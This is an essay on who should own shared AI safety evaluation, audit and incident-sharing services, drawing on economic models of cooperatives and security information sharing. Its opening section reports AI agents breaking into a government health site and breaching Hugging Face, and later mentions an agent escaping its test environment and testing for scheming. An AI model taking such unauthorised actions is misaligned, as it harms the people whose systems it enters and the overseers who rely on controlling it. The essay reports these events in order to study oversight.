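# Who should own shared AI safety services: developer consortia, commercial auditors and the evidence on each

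## Shared evaluation and incident services, and who can own them

A company that builds large AI models needs to know what those models can do, whether its safeguards work and what has gone wrong at other companies. It can find this out alone or use services that several developers share, such as common tests, outside audits and channels for reporting failures. A shared service could be owned by the developers acting together, a firm that sells assessments, a charity, a professional body or a government. The choice of owner could affect both how much developers spend on safety and how much others can trust the findings, and a choice that increases one may not increase the other.

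The choice of owner became urgent in the second half of 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) broke into an Australian government health site, and OpenAI told the government only in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). In July, other OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with its rivals Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories of a White House accord on AI safety, then announced that outside assessors would work inside their companies, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase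 of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026).

### What developers can share

An *evaluation* tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. According to OpenAI's survey reply in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), outside testers with early access to its o3 model did all three kinds. US and UK government institutes measured the model's skill in cyberattacks and biology, Apollo Research looked for scheming (the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not set), and the UK institute also probed an early version of the safeguards. *Red-teaming* is adversarial evaluation, in which the tester tries to make the system fail or misbehave. It may be nearly the only way to test agents. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said in an interview for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that an agent can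 meet so many situations that a repeatable test is very hard to build.

An *audit* is a check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine how the company protects its information, uses AI systems internally and makes decisions about safety, as well as the model itself. They argue that much of this evidence is confidential and some of it should stay that way, so publication cannot replace an auditor with access to it.

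Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, distinguishes assessors who generate new facts, for instance by attacking a safeguard, from those who weigh facts that mostly come from the company. He thinks the skills are so different that one organisation may have no good reason to do both. If he is right, evaluations and audits might benefit from having separate owners.

An *incident exchange* is a service through which organisations report failures, near misses and threats to one another. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguished this sharing from the reports that companies are legally required to send to a government, in workshop slides published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Sharing goes on more or less continuously and in several directions. Reporting typically runs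 one way, from industry to an authority, within a set time after an incident. Containing the damage is a separate job that the people involved have to do while the incident is still going on.

These services depend on *standards*, which set out what a sound test or audit must cover, and *accreditation*, in which a body vouches that an assessor is competent. AI has little of either. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to work out with every client what "good" means for that client's system. Brown would build accreditation first, because clients cannot tell from outside who can do the work.

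### Why sharing saves money, and why it is hard

Designing a good test can account for much of its cost. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs $5 million to design and $200,000 to run on one model. Six developers who each design their own test would spend $31.2 million in total. Sharing one design would reduce that to $6.2 million and let readers compare results across companies, which separate tests do not allow. The drawback is that any flaw in the shared design affects all six developers' results, whereas six separate teams would probably make different mistakes.

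Warnings take even less effort to share. Once one company learns how its agent escaped a test environment, five others can look for the same gap without having the accident themselves.

Companies still withhold some information from assessors. Assessors often need information that the developer regards as a trade secret to judge a risk. According to a person familiar with past dealings who spoke to Reuters (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*), this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Anthropic points out that some of the material would also help attackers.

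Liability is another reason for companies not to report incidents, since a regulator or plaintiff can use a near-miss report against the company that wrote it. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That same month, Australia's government announced mandatory incident reporting for the most advanced AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not address limits on how companies' disclosures could later be used. Assessors also worry about liability, because nobody has settled who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm.

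Rivalry can also discourage developers from sharing warnings, since a warning that spares a competitor an accident helps that competitor. A common standard can also be used to exclude competitors. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reported fears in the industry that the planned standards body would shut some competitors out of standard-setting, especially developers of open-source models.

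### Five kinds of owner

A *developer consortium* is a body owned or governed by the AI developers it serves, whatever its legal form. The Frontier Model Forum is one, and the planned standards authority would be another. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's founders have modelled it on the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. A *self-regulatory organisation* is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government regulator.

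An *outside evaluator* is an organisation that assesses developers without belonging to them. *Commercial auditors* are outside evaluators that sell assessments for profit. One is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Other outside evaluators are *non-profit evaluators*, such as METR, which studies how far AI systems can act autonomously. Faculty and METR are also becoming *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work within a developer with access to its internal systems and staff.

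An *association of evaluators* belongs to the assessors, much as an institute of accountants belongs to accountants. It is the least developed of the five in AI, and Brown told Fathom that the professional organisations were still "germinating". A *public institute* belongs to a government. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia plans to have the AI Safety Institute in its industry department assess models independently.

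Despite its name, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, to which METR belongs, is not a developer consortium, because a US government agency convened it. The literature on AI evaluation has not always considered joint ownership. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible arrangements into four: governments, governments with contractors, third parties on grants, and AI companies themselves. A body owned jointly by rival companies does not clearly fit any of these.

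Member-owned or non-profit providers can operate alongside for-profit ones, in what economists call a *mixed* market. The roster for o3, which included private consultants and a non-profit, was a small example.

### Four choices behind the word "owner"

Anyone who asks whether a consortium is better than a commercial auditor has bundled four questions into one.

*Residual control* is the right to decide whatever a contract or charter leaves open. If an evaluator has agreed to run twenty tests and the twelfth reveals unexpected behaviour, whoever holds residual control over the evaluator decides whether its staff drop the remaining eight to investigate. In a consortium, that is ultimately the developers. An independent evaluator can decide for itself, but the developer may still limit its access to evidence, because ownership of the evaluator doesn't determine who controls that evidence. Under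 Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which staff members the assessors can speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

In an *audited party pays* arrangement, the organisation under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. OpenAI said in its survey reply that it had paid private consultants in some instances and that payment did not depend on what they found. Paying regardless of findings removes the most direct pressure on consultants to report favourably, but a less direct pressure remains because the client decides whether to hire them again. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers supply it with model access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage.

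A developer that selects its assessor can influence the result without paying anything. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent *auditor shopping*, which means choosing an assessor to get the most favourable result. Anthropic and OpenAI currently pick their own reviewers, a practice experts criticised in a Reuters report carried by CNA. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases.

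Publication rights differ even between assessors with the same kind of owner. SecureBio and METR are both non-profits that review Anthropic's work, but only SecureBio currently needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can still require METR to make narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it obtained OpenAI's consent to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

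These rights matter because auditors often see private evidence and give the public only their conclusions. Buck Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult. Readers then have little basis for judging a conclusion except who the auditor is and what terms bind it.

| Kind of owner and example | Residual control over the provider | Who pays | Who selects the assessor | Who decides on publication |
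|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer consortium: Frontier Model Forum | Member developers | Member developers | No assessor; members inform one another | Members choose what to share |
| Commercial auditor: Faculty at Anthropic | Accenture | Anthropic and Accenture both invest in capacity; no settled system for funding assessments | Anthropic | Rights still more limited than METR's |
| Non-profit evaluator: METR at Anthropic | METR | METR's own funders; developers supply access and tokens | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions |
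| Association of evaluators: usual form in other professions | Member evaluators | Members, through dues | Usually the client, among accredited assessors | Depends on each assessor's contract |
| Public institute: Australia's AI Safety Institute, as planned | Australian government | Taxpayers | Australian government | Not yet settled |

Anthropic selected both a business and a charity, so the two rows differ in ownership and funding but not in who made the selection. Of the five, only the Australian plan would have someone outside the industry select the assessor. Differences in funding and selection can confound comparisons of ownership. If a study finds that commercial auditors are more lenient than member-owned bodies, but only the commercial auditors were hired and paid by their clients, the study can't show whether ownership or payment made them lenient.

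### Safety spending and the level of risk

*Safety investment* is what a developer spends to make failures less likely or less harmful. Risk is what remains, and a simple measure of it is expected harm, R = p × H, where p is the chance of a serious failure in a year and H is the damage it would do. More capable models can raise p or H even as safety investment lowers them.

In another invented example, a developer faces a 2 per cent chance of a failure that would cost $1 billion, so expected harm is $20 million. Its next model would double both numbers, to 4 per cent and $2 billion, raising expected harm to $80 million. The developer spends more on safeguards and brings the chance back to 2 per cent, which lowers expected harm to $40 million. That is half of what it would have been without the extra spending, but still twice what it was the year before.

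Spending can also fall with no loss of safety. The six developers who pooled their biology test each cut their spending on it from $5.2 million to about $1 million and ran a test of the same quality. Judged by spending alone, they would wrongly appear to have cut back on safety.

Buck Shlegeris distinguishes between whether a developer is handling its current risks and whether it is on track to handle later ones. Assessors do not measure either one directly. Current risks may stay inconsequential until shortly before they become severe, so a good result today can mean little. Judging preparedness avoids that problem but depends on disputed assumptions about the future. Spending on monitoring and security is perhaps a closer measure of preparedness, but a company can spend a lot and still prepare badly.

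### What each kind of evidence can show

No published study appears to have measured how the ownership of a shared AI safety service affects safety spending. The services are too new, and the developers too few, for such a study. The answer has to come from several kinds of indirect evidence, each with different weaknesses.

Economic theory can show which incentives an arrangement creates and why, but not how large the effects are or whether the assumptions fit AI developers. An experiment can isolate the effect of how assessors are paid by randomly assigning firms to different payment terms. A natural experiment compares firms that a new rule happens to affect with firms it doesn't, though there is more doubt about whether the two groups were alike to begin with. Both provide strong evidence about the industry they study, but whether the findings apply to AI is a matter of judgement.

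Statistical studies cover more firms and longer periods, but the firms chose for themselves whether to join an industry programme. Companies with poor records may join to deflect criticism, and careful companies may join because it requires little of them, so members and non-members may differ before the programme has any effect. Case histories show the order of events and the reasons people gave, including why an institution failed or survived, but they have no comparison group, and writers tend to pick the famous successes and disasters. Observations of AI bodies concern the relevant organisations directly, but much of this evidence consists of companies' own announcements, and most of the arrangements for embedded evaluators were only weeks or months old at the end of 2026. Legal texts establish what companies may or must do, but not whether they do it.

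An experiment should therefore count for more than a case history in judging what caused a change in an assessor's honesty. Case histories are the better guide to whether an arrangement can survive twenty years of commercial pressure, since an experiment that ran for two years offers little evidence about that.

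## Theory: member ownership compared with outside ownership

Investors own most large companies, but many other businesses are owned by their customers, suppliers or staff. Economists have tried to explain why, and their answers bear on whether AI developers should own a shared safety service or buy it from somebody else. They had farm supplies, stock exchanges and computer security in mind, though, and AI developers only partly resemble those industries.

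### The cost of buying and the cost of owning

*Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) restates a theory that Hansmann set out at length in his 1996 book *The Ownership of Enterprise*. He defines an owner as someone who has both the right to control a firm and the right to keep whatever it earns after paying its costs. In practice, owners nearly always also deal with the firm as lenders, suppliers, workers or customers. Hansmann calls everyone who deals with the firm in these ways its *patrons* and asks which group of them should own it.

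Patrons who don't own the firm have to rely on contracts with it, and the firm can often take advantage of them. Orts, in a review also titled *The Ownership of Enterprise*, finds six sources of these contracting costs in the book, including monopoly power, dependence on one supplier after years of dealing with it, and knowing less about quality than the seller does. Making the patrons owners takes away the firm's reason to exploit them. But owners must supervise managers, bear losses and reach decisions together, all of which costs something. Hansmann argues that the most efficient owner is the group that makes the total of both kinds of cost as small as possible:

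total cost when group j owns the firm = O(j) + C(1, j) + C(2, j) + ... + C(n, j)

O(j) is group j's cost of owning the firm. C(i, j) is group i's cost of dealing with the firm by contract when group j owns it. Each C depends on j because the choice of owner affects the other groups. For example, customers might fare worse if suppliers owned the firm.

Some of Hansmann's cases resemble shared AI services. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers could not easily tell what was in the fertiliser they bought. Investor-owned producers exploited this, so farmers set up supply cooperatives. Investor-owned firms won the market back only once buyers could verify quality, which federal disclosure rules helped them do. An AI developer that can't judge an assessor's skill has a similar reason to set up its own testing body with other developers, and accreditation would weaken that reason.

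Visa began as a credit card system owned by Bank of America, which licensed it to other banks. Those banks worried that Bank of America could exploit them once they depended on the system, and their resistance limited its growth until Bank of America sold it to them. An incident exchange owned by one AI developer would probably meet the same resistance from its rivals, which is an argument for joint ownership or an owner outside the industry.

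Hansmann weighs these advantages against the difficulty of deciding together, which he thinks is often decisive. Owners with different interests spend time arguing and forming coalitions, and may still make a bad decision. Farm marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread their risks, because wheat growers agree with one another more easily than they would with cranberry growers. Some leading law firms once divided their profits among partners strictly by age, apparently to avoid fights over who deserved more.

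Firms with only two or three owners are an exception, because their owners often have quite different interests. Hansmann infers that groups this small can settle their differences by negotiation, but he knows of no systematic evidence on how many owners are too many for this to work. Joint ownership by people with different interests might become rare as soon as a third owner joins, or it might decline gradually up to five or six owners.

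Co-owners also tend to insist on equal treatment, which makes it harder for a body they own to discipline any of them. Franchisees (local businesses that trade under a shared brand) jointly own many hardware and grocery chains, but rarely fast-food chains. Hansmann's likely explanation is that one bad restaurant damages the whole brand, so the brand's owner must be ready to expel bad operators, and co-owners find it hard to expel one another. A standards body owned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have this problem whenever one of the three broke its rules.

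These are inferences from which kinds of firm survive, and they assume that ownership is fairly easy to change when an arrangement works badly. That assumption is reasonable for hardware chains that have competed for decades, but not yet for AI safety bodies.

### A vote or a price

Hansmann's theory explains who ends up as owner. *The Governance of Exchanges* (Hart and Moore, 1996) compares how well cooperatives and outside owners perform, and finds that a cooperative becomes relatively less efficient as its members' interests become more skewed and as its environment becomes more competitive.

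*Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (Hart and Moore, 1998) explains what goes wrong under each arrangement. A cooperative gives every member one vote, so its decisions follow the median member, who wants the service more than half the members do and less than the other half. An outside owner pursues profit, so its decisions follow the marginal customer, who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. Either person may differ from the average user, but whether a service is worth its cost to the whole group depends on the average value users place on it.

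A made-up example shows how this can favour either owner. A test suite costs $12 million to build and nothing more to use. Three developers value it at $9 million, $8 million and $5 million, or $22 million altogether, so building it would produce a gain of $10 million. As joint owners they would pay $4 million each, which is less than the suite is worth to any of them, so all three would vote to build it.

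Now suppose an outside owner builds the suite and has to charge everyone the same price. It could earn 9 by selling to one developer at 9, 16 by selling to two at 8, or 15 by selling to all three at 5. It charges 8, so the third developer doesn't buy. The suite is worth 17 to the two buyers, which leaves a gain of only 5 after the cost of building it.

The result reverses if the three developers value the suite at 15, 2 and 2. The suite is still worth building, since its total value is 19. But two of the three would each pay 4 for something worth 2 to them, so the members vote it down and gain nothing. The outside owner sells it to the first developer for 15 and makes a profit of 3.

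| What the suite is worth to each developer | Gain if members vote and share costs equally | Gain if an outside owner charges one price | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 15, 2 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

In the second row, the average value is about 6.3, well above each member's share of the cost, but the median is 2. "Skewed interests" here refers to this gap between the average and the median. Kremer (1997) described a similar problem in worker cooperatives, where members vote to redistribute pay when the median member's ability differs from the average, which distorts how hard they work.

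An outside owner's focus on the marginal customer can affect quality as well as price. In the earlier example, where three developers value the suite at 9, 8 and 5, suppose an extra module would cost 2.4 and be worth 4 to the keenest developer and 1 to each of the others. As members, all three would vote for the module, since each would pay only 0.8. An outside owner would leave it out, because it would raise revenue by only 2, from 16 to 18. This fits one of Hart and Moore's main results, that members who rank the options in the same way vote unanimously for the efficient one, while an outside owner typically does not choose it.

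Their other main result is that an outside owner is fully efficient under perfect competition. In the example, a rival selling an equivalent suite at 5 would force the owner to match that price. All three developers would then buy, and the gain would return to 10. A cooperative typically does worse under perfect competition, because it uses any cost advantage over the market to shield its members from competitive pressure.

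Stock exchanges seem to fit this pattern. Brokers and dealers traditionally owned the major exchanges as cooperatives. Hansmann argues that the exchanges later shifted to investor ownership because new trading technology increased competition and so reduced their market power.

Competition between test suites keeps an outside owner's price down, but it may be expensive. A second suite would cost another 12, bringing the total to 24, and the service is worth only 22 to the developers unless the second suite catches dangers that the first one misses. Separately designed tests might well do that, so the argument for competing auditors depends partly on how different their tests are.

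### Getting a shared service started

A shared service may be useful with ten members but worthless with two, so everyone has a reason to wait for others to join. *Growth and Sustainability of Managed Security Services Networks* (Gupta and Zhdanov, 2012) models this problem for firms that pool their defences against computer attacks. These networks resemble an AI incident exchange in that each new member brings experience of attacks the others may not have seen.

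In the model, a network of N identical firms produces value V(N) and needs resources R(N). Value rises with each new member, but by less each time. Costs rise by more each time, because a bigger network attracts more attacks and needs more complicated management. The net benefit is

W(N) = V(N) − R(N)

and in a very small network it can be negative. Early members hesitate because they would pay more than they get back until the network reaches a *critical mass*, the size at which value catches up with cost.

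Somebody therefore has to cover the early losses. In a consortium, the founders split them equally. Later members pay a joining fee that reimburses the earlier ones, so that everyone ends up bearing the same share. A for-profit owner covers the losses itself. It lets the first clients in free, then charges each later client what the network is worth to that client.

In the model, this start-up cost makes the best size for a consortium larger or leaves it unchanged. The members admit newcomers for as long as doing so raises the net benefit per member, (W(N) − C)/N, where C is the initial investment. If C is zero, members prefer to stop early and divide the benefit among fewer firms, but an investment to recover gives them a reason to admit more, because each newcomer covers part of it.

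The start-up cost does not affect the size a for-profit owner aims for, because one more paying client is worth the same to the owner however much it has already spent. The cost only determines whether the business is worth starting.

Gupta and Zhdanov illustrate this with V(N) = 10√N and R(N) = 0.1N² + 17. Total net benefit peaks at 4.9, with nine firms. Four founders would need no initial investment, and their consortium would do best to stop at seven members. Two founders would have to invest about 3.26 and would do best with eight. A single founder would have to invest 7.1 and would never recover it, because it exceeds the maximum net benefit.

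If a for-profit network can start, it ends up at least as large as the consortium. It can grow past nine firms if the newest client's payment is enough to compensate existing clients for the benefit they lose. The outside owner in the test-suite example served fewer developers than the members did because it charged them all the same price, whereas Gupta and Zhdanov let the owner charge each client a different price. If the test suite's owner could also vary its price, it would charge 9, 8 and 5, serve every developer and produce the full gain of 10, all of which it would keep. In the skewed case it would produce the full 7.

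An auditor that negotiates a separate contract with each developer could come fairly close to this. But it would still have to find out what its service is worth to each developer, and the developers have an incentive to understate that.

One of the paper's two simulations, described in its appendix, tests the assumption that larger networks attract more attacks but are better at stopping them. Gupta and Zhdanov took 20,000 connections from a public dataset of network traffic, split them at random among 20 imaginary firms and pooled the firms' data one firm at a time. They trained a classifier (a program that sorts traffic into normal connections and types of attack) on the pooled data and used its error rate to represent the chance that an attack would succeed. The error rate fell as the pool grew.

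That is weaker support than it looks, because the test traffic was a copy of the training traffic. With a larger pool, the classifier had already seen more of the test cases. This alone could lower the error rate, even if the classifier got no better at recognising new attacks.

The other simulation drops the assumption that all firms are identical. Gupta and Zhdanov generated 10,000 random sequences of clients, in which the largest client could be up to three times the size of the smallest. A for-profit network was worth starting in 4,940 of the runs and had 8.5 members on average. A consortium with two founders was worth starting in 9,965 runs but averaged 5.9 members. Some of this difference comes from the set-up, because the for-profit owner had to finance the network from its first client while the consortium began with two.

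In practice, for-profit providers dominate the computer security market. Gupta and Zhdanov argue that this is partly because early clients get free access from a for-profit provider, but have to put money into a consortium and hope it grows. That might matter less to large AI developers than to small ones, because large developers can easily afford the founding costs of a test suite.

### Owners who also take part

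Yoo, Choudhary and Mukhopadhyay (2007), in *Electronic B2B Marketplaces with Different Ownership Structures*, more strongly favour ownership by participants. They compare online marketplaces owned by the buyers or suppliers who trade there with neutral marketplaces owned by a third party. Buyers and suppliers each gain when more of the other group join. A neutral owner benefits from that growth only through the prices it charges, while an owner that also trades in the marketplace benefits directly as well. The trading owner therefore sets prices that attract more of both groups, and the result is better for society overall.

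For an incident exchange, this would give developers who own it a reason to keep membership cheap, since every new member is a source of warnings. In an earlier model of cash-machine networks by McAndrews and Rob, joint ownership by banks also produced a larger network than a single owner would. Gupta and Zhdanov, who cite that model, reach the opposite conclusion. The earlier model assumes that a bigger network is always more valuable, while in theirs each addition also brings new costs, which eventually outweigh the benefit.

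The effect of adding members could differ between AI safety services. Another developer can use an existing test suite at little extra cost, which is closer to the cash-machine case. Another member of an incident exchange brings more warnings but could also leak details of an unfixed weakness. Members might therefore sensibly want an open test suite but a fairly small exchange.

Rivalry complicates this further. Yoo and colleagues assume a very large number of tiny buyers and suppliers, none of which gains by keeping another out. If three large developers own a standards body and a fourth wants to join, the three may value the fourth's warnings but still prefer that it struggle without access.

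### Few developers, of very different sizes

Most of these models involve many members, or members who are alike. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI systems, and having so few members could make joint ownership work better than the voting model implies. In the case where the suite costs 12 and is worth 15, 2 and 2 to the three members, they would vote it down if they had to pay equal shares, but three companies could negotiate. If the developer that values the suite at 15 paid 9 and the others paid 1.5 each, they would cover the cost and all three would benefit.

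Hart and Moore rule out such bargains by assuming that members have private information. A developer that says the suite is worth only 2 to it might be telling the truth or might be trying to pay less. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far AI developers could overcome this problem. The developers know a good deal about each other's products, but they also compete and keep secrets. Bargaining would become harder as a consortium grew beyond its founders.

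A consortium can be efficient even if its members differ in size. Developers that value the suite at 30, 10 and 5 would all vote to pay 4 for it. Inefficiency arises when differences in size or strategy lead a majority to choose the less efficient option. For instance, a developer that lets anyone download its models can't recall them, so it needs to know before release how easily users could remove the safeguards. A developer that runs its models only on its own computers may care more about tests of its monitoring. If they share a budget, each will see some of the other's tests as a waste of money.

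One remedy is to allocate votes and costs based on how much each member uses the service. Hansmann notes that farm marketing cooperatives commonly give members votes in proportion to the value of the crops they supply. In an AI consortium, this would stop several small developers from blocking a test that the largest developer badly needs. It would also give the largest developer the most influence over the tests its own models have to pass.

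### When the result has to convince outsiders

Much of a safety evaluation's value depends on whether people outside the company believe it, and the models leave this out. The farmers who bought bad fertiliser put it on their own fields, so they had every reason to make their cooperative honest. A developer that buys a lenient evaluation may be satisfied with it, while the harm falls on the customers, regulators and members of the public who relied on the result. Giving buyers ownership protects them from a dishonest seller, but it doesn't protect third parties whom buyer and seller would both be content to mislead.

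Hansmann's formula can account for this with one change. It adds up costs only for the firm's buyers and suppliers, and readers of a published evaluation are usually neither. If readers count as another group, C(readers, j) is the cost to them of relying on results when group j owns the evaluator. That cost could be high when the developers under evaluation own the evaluator, or when investors own it and its profits depend on pleasing those developers.

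Readers are too scattered to own the evaluator. For situations like this, Hansmann points to non-profit organisations, which are barred from distributing their earnings to the people who control them. His main example is a charity that delivers food to distant famine victims, where donors cannot check what their money bought. Because the managers can't pocket the savings from doing a poor job, they have less reason to do one. Pride, professionalism and commitment to the organisation's goals are supposed to keep them working hard.

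The argument gives some support to non-profit evaluators such as METR, though a ban on distributing profits doesn't stop an evaluator from depending on developers for access. Hansmann also cautions against treating the prevalence of non-profits in an industry as strong evidence that they suit it. Their managers gain nothing financially from converting them into ordinary companies, so a non-profit can last in an industry where it is no longer the best arrangement.

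In the test-suite example, lower credibility can make member ownership worse than outside ownership. When the suite was worth 9, 8 and 5 to the three developers, members produced a gain of 10 and an outside owner produced 5. Suppose outsiders trust the results less if developers own the suite, and this reduces its value to each developer by the same percentage. Once the reduction passes about 23 per cent, the members' gain drops below 5 and the outside owner does better, even though it serves only two of the three developers. This assumes that people fully believe the outside owner, and they may not if the developers choose and pay it. Economists have modelled certifiers with that problem separately.

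Credibility matters much less for an incident exchange, because its main users are the developers themselves, and a warning about a flaw in a test environment is useful to them even if the public never hears of it. The models of member ownership therefore fit exchanges better than they fit published evaluations. The models' weak point is free-riding, which Gupta and Zhdanov exclude by assuming that prices already account for every effect members have on one another. A joining fee can make each member pay its share of the costs, but it can't make a member report an embarrassing failure to its competitors. Models of information sharing address that problem directly.

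## Theory: how shared services and rival providers change safety spending

When members of an exchange share what they have learned, each has a reason to learn less for itself. Two models from computer security lead to different conclusions about whether members end up spending less, because they are based on different assumptions about what a firm gains from being secure.

### When shared knowledge replaces spending

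Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms, each of which loses a fixed amount if someone breaks into its systems. Spending on security makes a break-in less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If one firm shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other. They assume that neither firm profits from an attack on the other, so that they can study obstacles to sharing other than rivalry.

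In the simplest version of the model, a dollar of the other firm's shared spending does the same work as some fraction of a dollar of one's own. The following invented example has that form. Two AI developers each face an accident that would cost 100. One spends x on safety and its rival spends r, and a share s of what each learns reaches the other. The first developer's chance of an accident is

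p = 1 / (1 + x + s × r)

and it chooses x to make its expected loss plus its spending as small as possible:

100 / (1 + x + s × r) + x

An extra unit of spending reduces the expected loss by 100/(1 + x + s × r)². The developer keeps spending until that reduction falls to 1, the cost of the unit. This happens when 1 + x + s × r = 10, so the chance of an accident is 1 in 10 for any value of s. The rival faces the same choice, so both spend x = 9/(1 + s).

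Without an exchange, s is 0 and each developer spends 9. With an exchange that passes on half of what each one learns, each spends 6. The risk is 10 per cent in both cases, because the developers use the whole benefit of sharing to cut their budgets.

They also spend less than would be best for them together. When each spends 6, one more unit of spending costs a developer 1 and saves it 1, but also saves its rival 0.5, which the developer ignores. If they chose a common level of spending, x, to minimise their combined costs, they would set 150/(1 + 1.5x)² = 1, which gives x of about 7.5 and a risk of about 8.2 per cent. Gordon and colleagues prove more generally that when firms choose separately, a small increase in spending by either one would leave the pair better off.

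Now suppose a second exchange opens and the reports are split between the two, so s falls to 0.25. Each developer then spends 9/1.25 = 7.2, a fifth more than before, and the risk is still 10 per cent.

| Arrangement | Each developer spends | Risk | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 9 | 10% | 19 |
| One exchange, developers choose separately | 6 | 10% | 16 |
| One exchange, developers choose together | 7.5 | 8.2% | 15.7 |
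| Two exchanges, developers choose separately | 7.2 | 10% | 17.2 |

A developer consortium with the power to set its members' budgets would aim for the spending level in the third row, but it would still count only the developers' own losses. If every accident also caused the public a loss of 100, the best level of spending would be about 10.9 per developer, with a risk of 5.8 per cent.

### Why members withhold

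So far s has been fixed, as if the exchange could force its members to report. Gordon and colleagues also consider the case where each firm decides how much to share and learns the other's decision before setting its budget. They conclude that the firms share nothing without extra incentives.

Suppose one of the two developers stops sharing while its rival still passes on half of what it learns. The rival gets no help and spends 9 on research. Half of that research reaches the developer that withheld, which then needs to spend only 4.5. Its total cost falls from 16 to 14.5, while the rival's rises to 19. If both withhold, each has a total cost of 19. Withholding therefore lowers a developer's total cost if its rival shares, because the rival has to do more of its own research and passes half of it on. If the rival doesn't share, withholding makes no difference to the developer's cost. Each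 developer has this incentive to withhold even though neither wants the other to have an accident.

Gordon and colleagues propose a charge to correct this. Each member would pay for the other members' losses and receive a fixed sum equal to what those losses would be on average if everyone behaved well. In the example, a developer would pay 100 whenever its rival had an accident and receive about 8.2 every period. The payments would cancel out on average if both behaved well, but a developer would pay for any losses its silence caused its rival. An exchange running this scheme would have to verify losses and know how likely accidents are when everyone behaves well. AI developers are a long way from knowing that likelihood.

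### When sharing changes the risk as well

The unchanged 10 per cent comes from the assumption that shared lessons do exactly the same job as a developer's own work. Gordon and colleagues also study a more general case, in which shared lessons either reduce the usefulness of a firm's own spending or leave it unchanged. In that case, sharing still never raises spending, but security can improve or get worse.

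One of their formulas multiplies the two kinds of protection, roughly as if an accident required two separate safeguards to fail:

p = 1 / ((1 + x) × (1 + s × r))

With a loss of 100 and no exchange, each developer again spends 9 and faces a 10 per cent risk. When half of the learning gets through, each spends about 4.5 and the risk falls to 5.5 per cent. Splitting the reports between two exchanges, so that s is 0.25, raises spending to about 5.5 and the risk to 6.5 per cent. Higher spending would therefore be a misleading sign that the second exchange had improved safety.

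In another of their examples, sharing leads a firm to cut its security spending too far, from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off, since it saves more on security than it loses from the extra breaches, but people outside the firm who would suffer from a breach might be worse off.

### When customers reward security

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, find that sharing security information and investing in security reinforce each other. When one firm does more of either, its rival does more of both. They say their result differs from that of Gordon and colleagues mainly because security in their model also attracts customers, whereas in the earlier model it only prevents losses.

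Suppose we change the first example so that customers believe in a developer's safety work only if the developer belongs to an exchange. Each unit a member spends on safety then brings in 0.64 of extra profit, so its net cost is only 0.36. With s at 0.5, each developer spends about 10.4, more than the 9 it would spend with no exchange, and the risk falls to 6 per cent.

Gal-Or and Ghose's own mechanism is less direct. Two firms with competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. A firm that shares risks a leak that could drive away customers. But its information also makes the rival's security efforts more credible and cheaper, which increases demand for the rival's product. The rival can then charge more, which lets the first firm raise its price too. Sharing is profitable because it reduces price competition, until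 the risk of leaks outweighs the gain.

This incentive is strongest when firms are large and their products are similar, which describes the leading AI developers fairly well. But it depends on two conditions that may not hold for them. The first is that a firm's membership of an exchange reassures customers. If one company's shared breach report instead made customers suspicious of its competitors, firms in the model would share nothing. That could easily happen with AI agents, since a customer who reads that one company's agent escaped its test environment may wonder whether other companies' agents could do the same.

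The other condition concerns security costs that grow with sales. Sharing a lesson that lowers these costs makes each unit cheaper for a rival to supply. The rival then cuts its prices, so firms share less. A developer that pays to monitor every query has costs of this kind. It might tell competitors about a flaw in a test environment but not about a cheaper way to monitor queries.

In a footnote, Gal-Or and Ghose say that "investment" in their model can also mean the level of security a firm attains, which sharing lets the firm reach at lower cost. With that meaning, their result is compatible with smaller budgets. In the example with two separate safeguards, security also improved while spending fell, so the two papers disagree more about spending than about safety.

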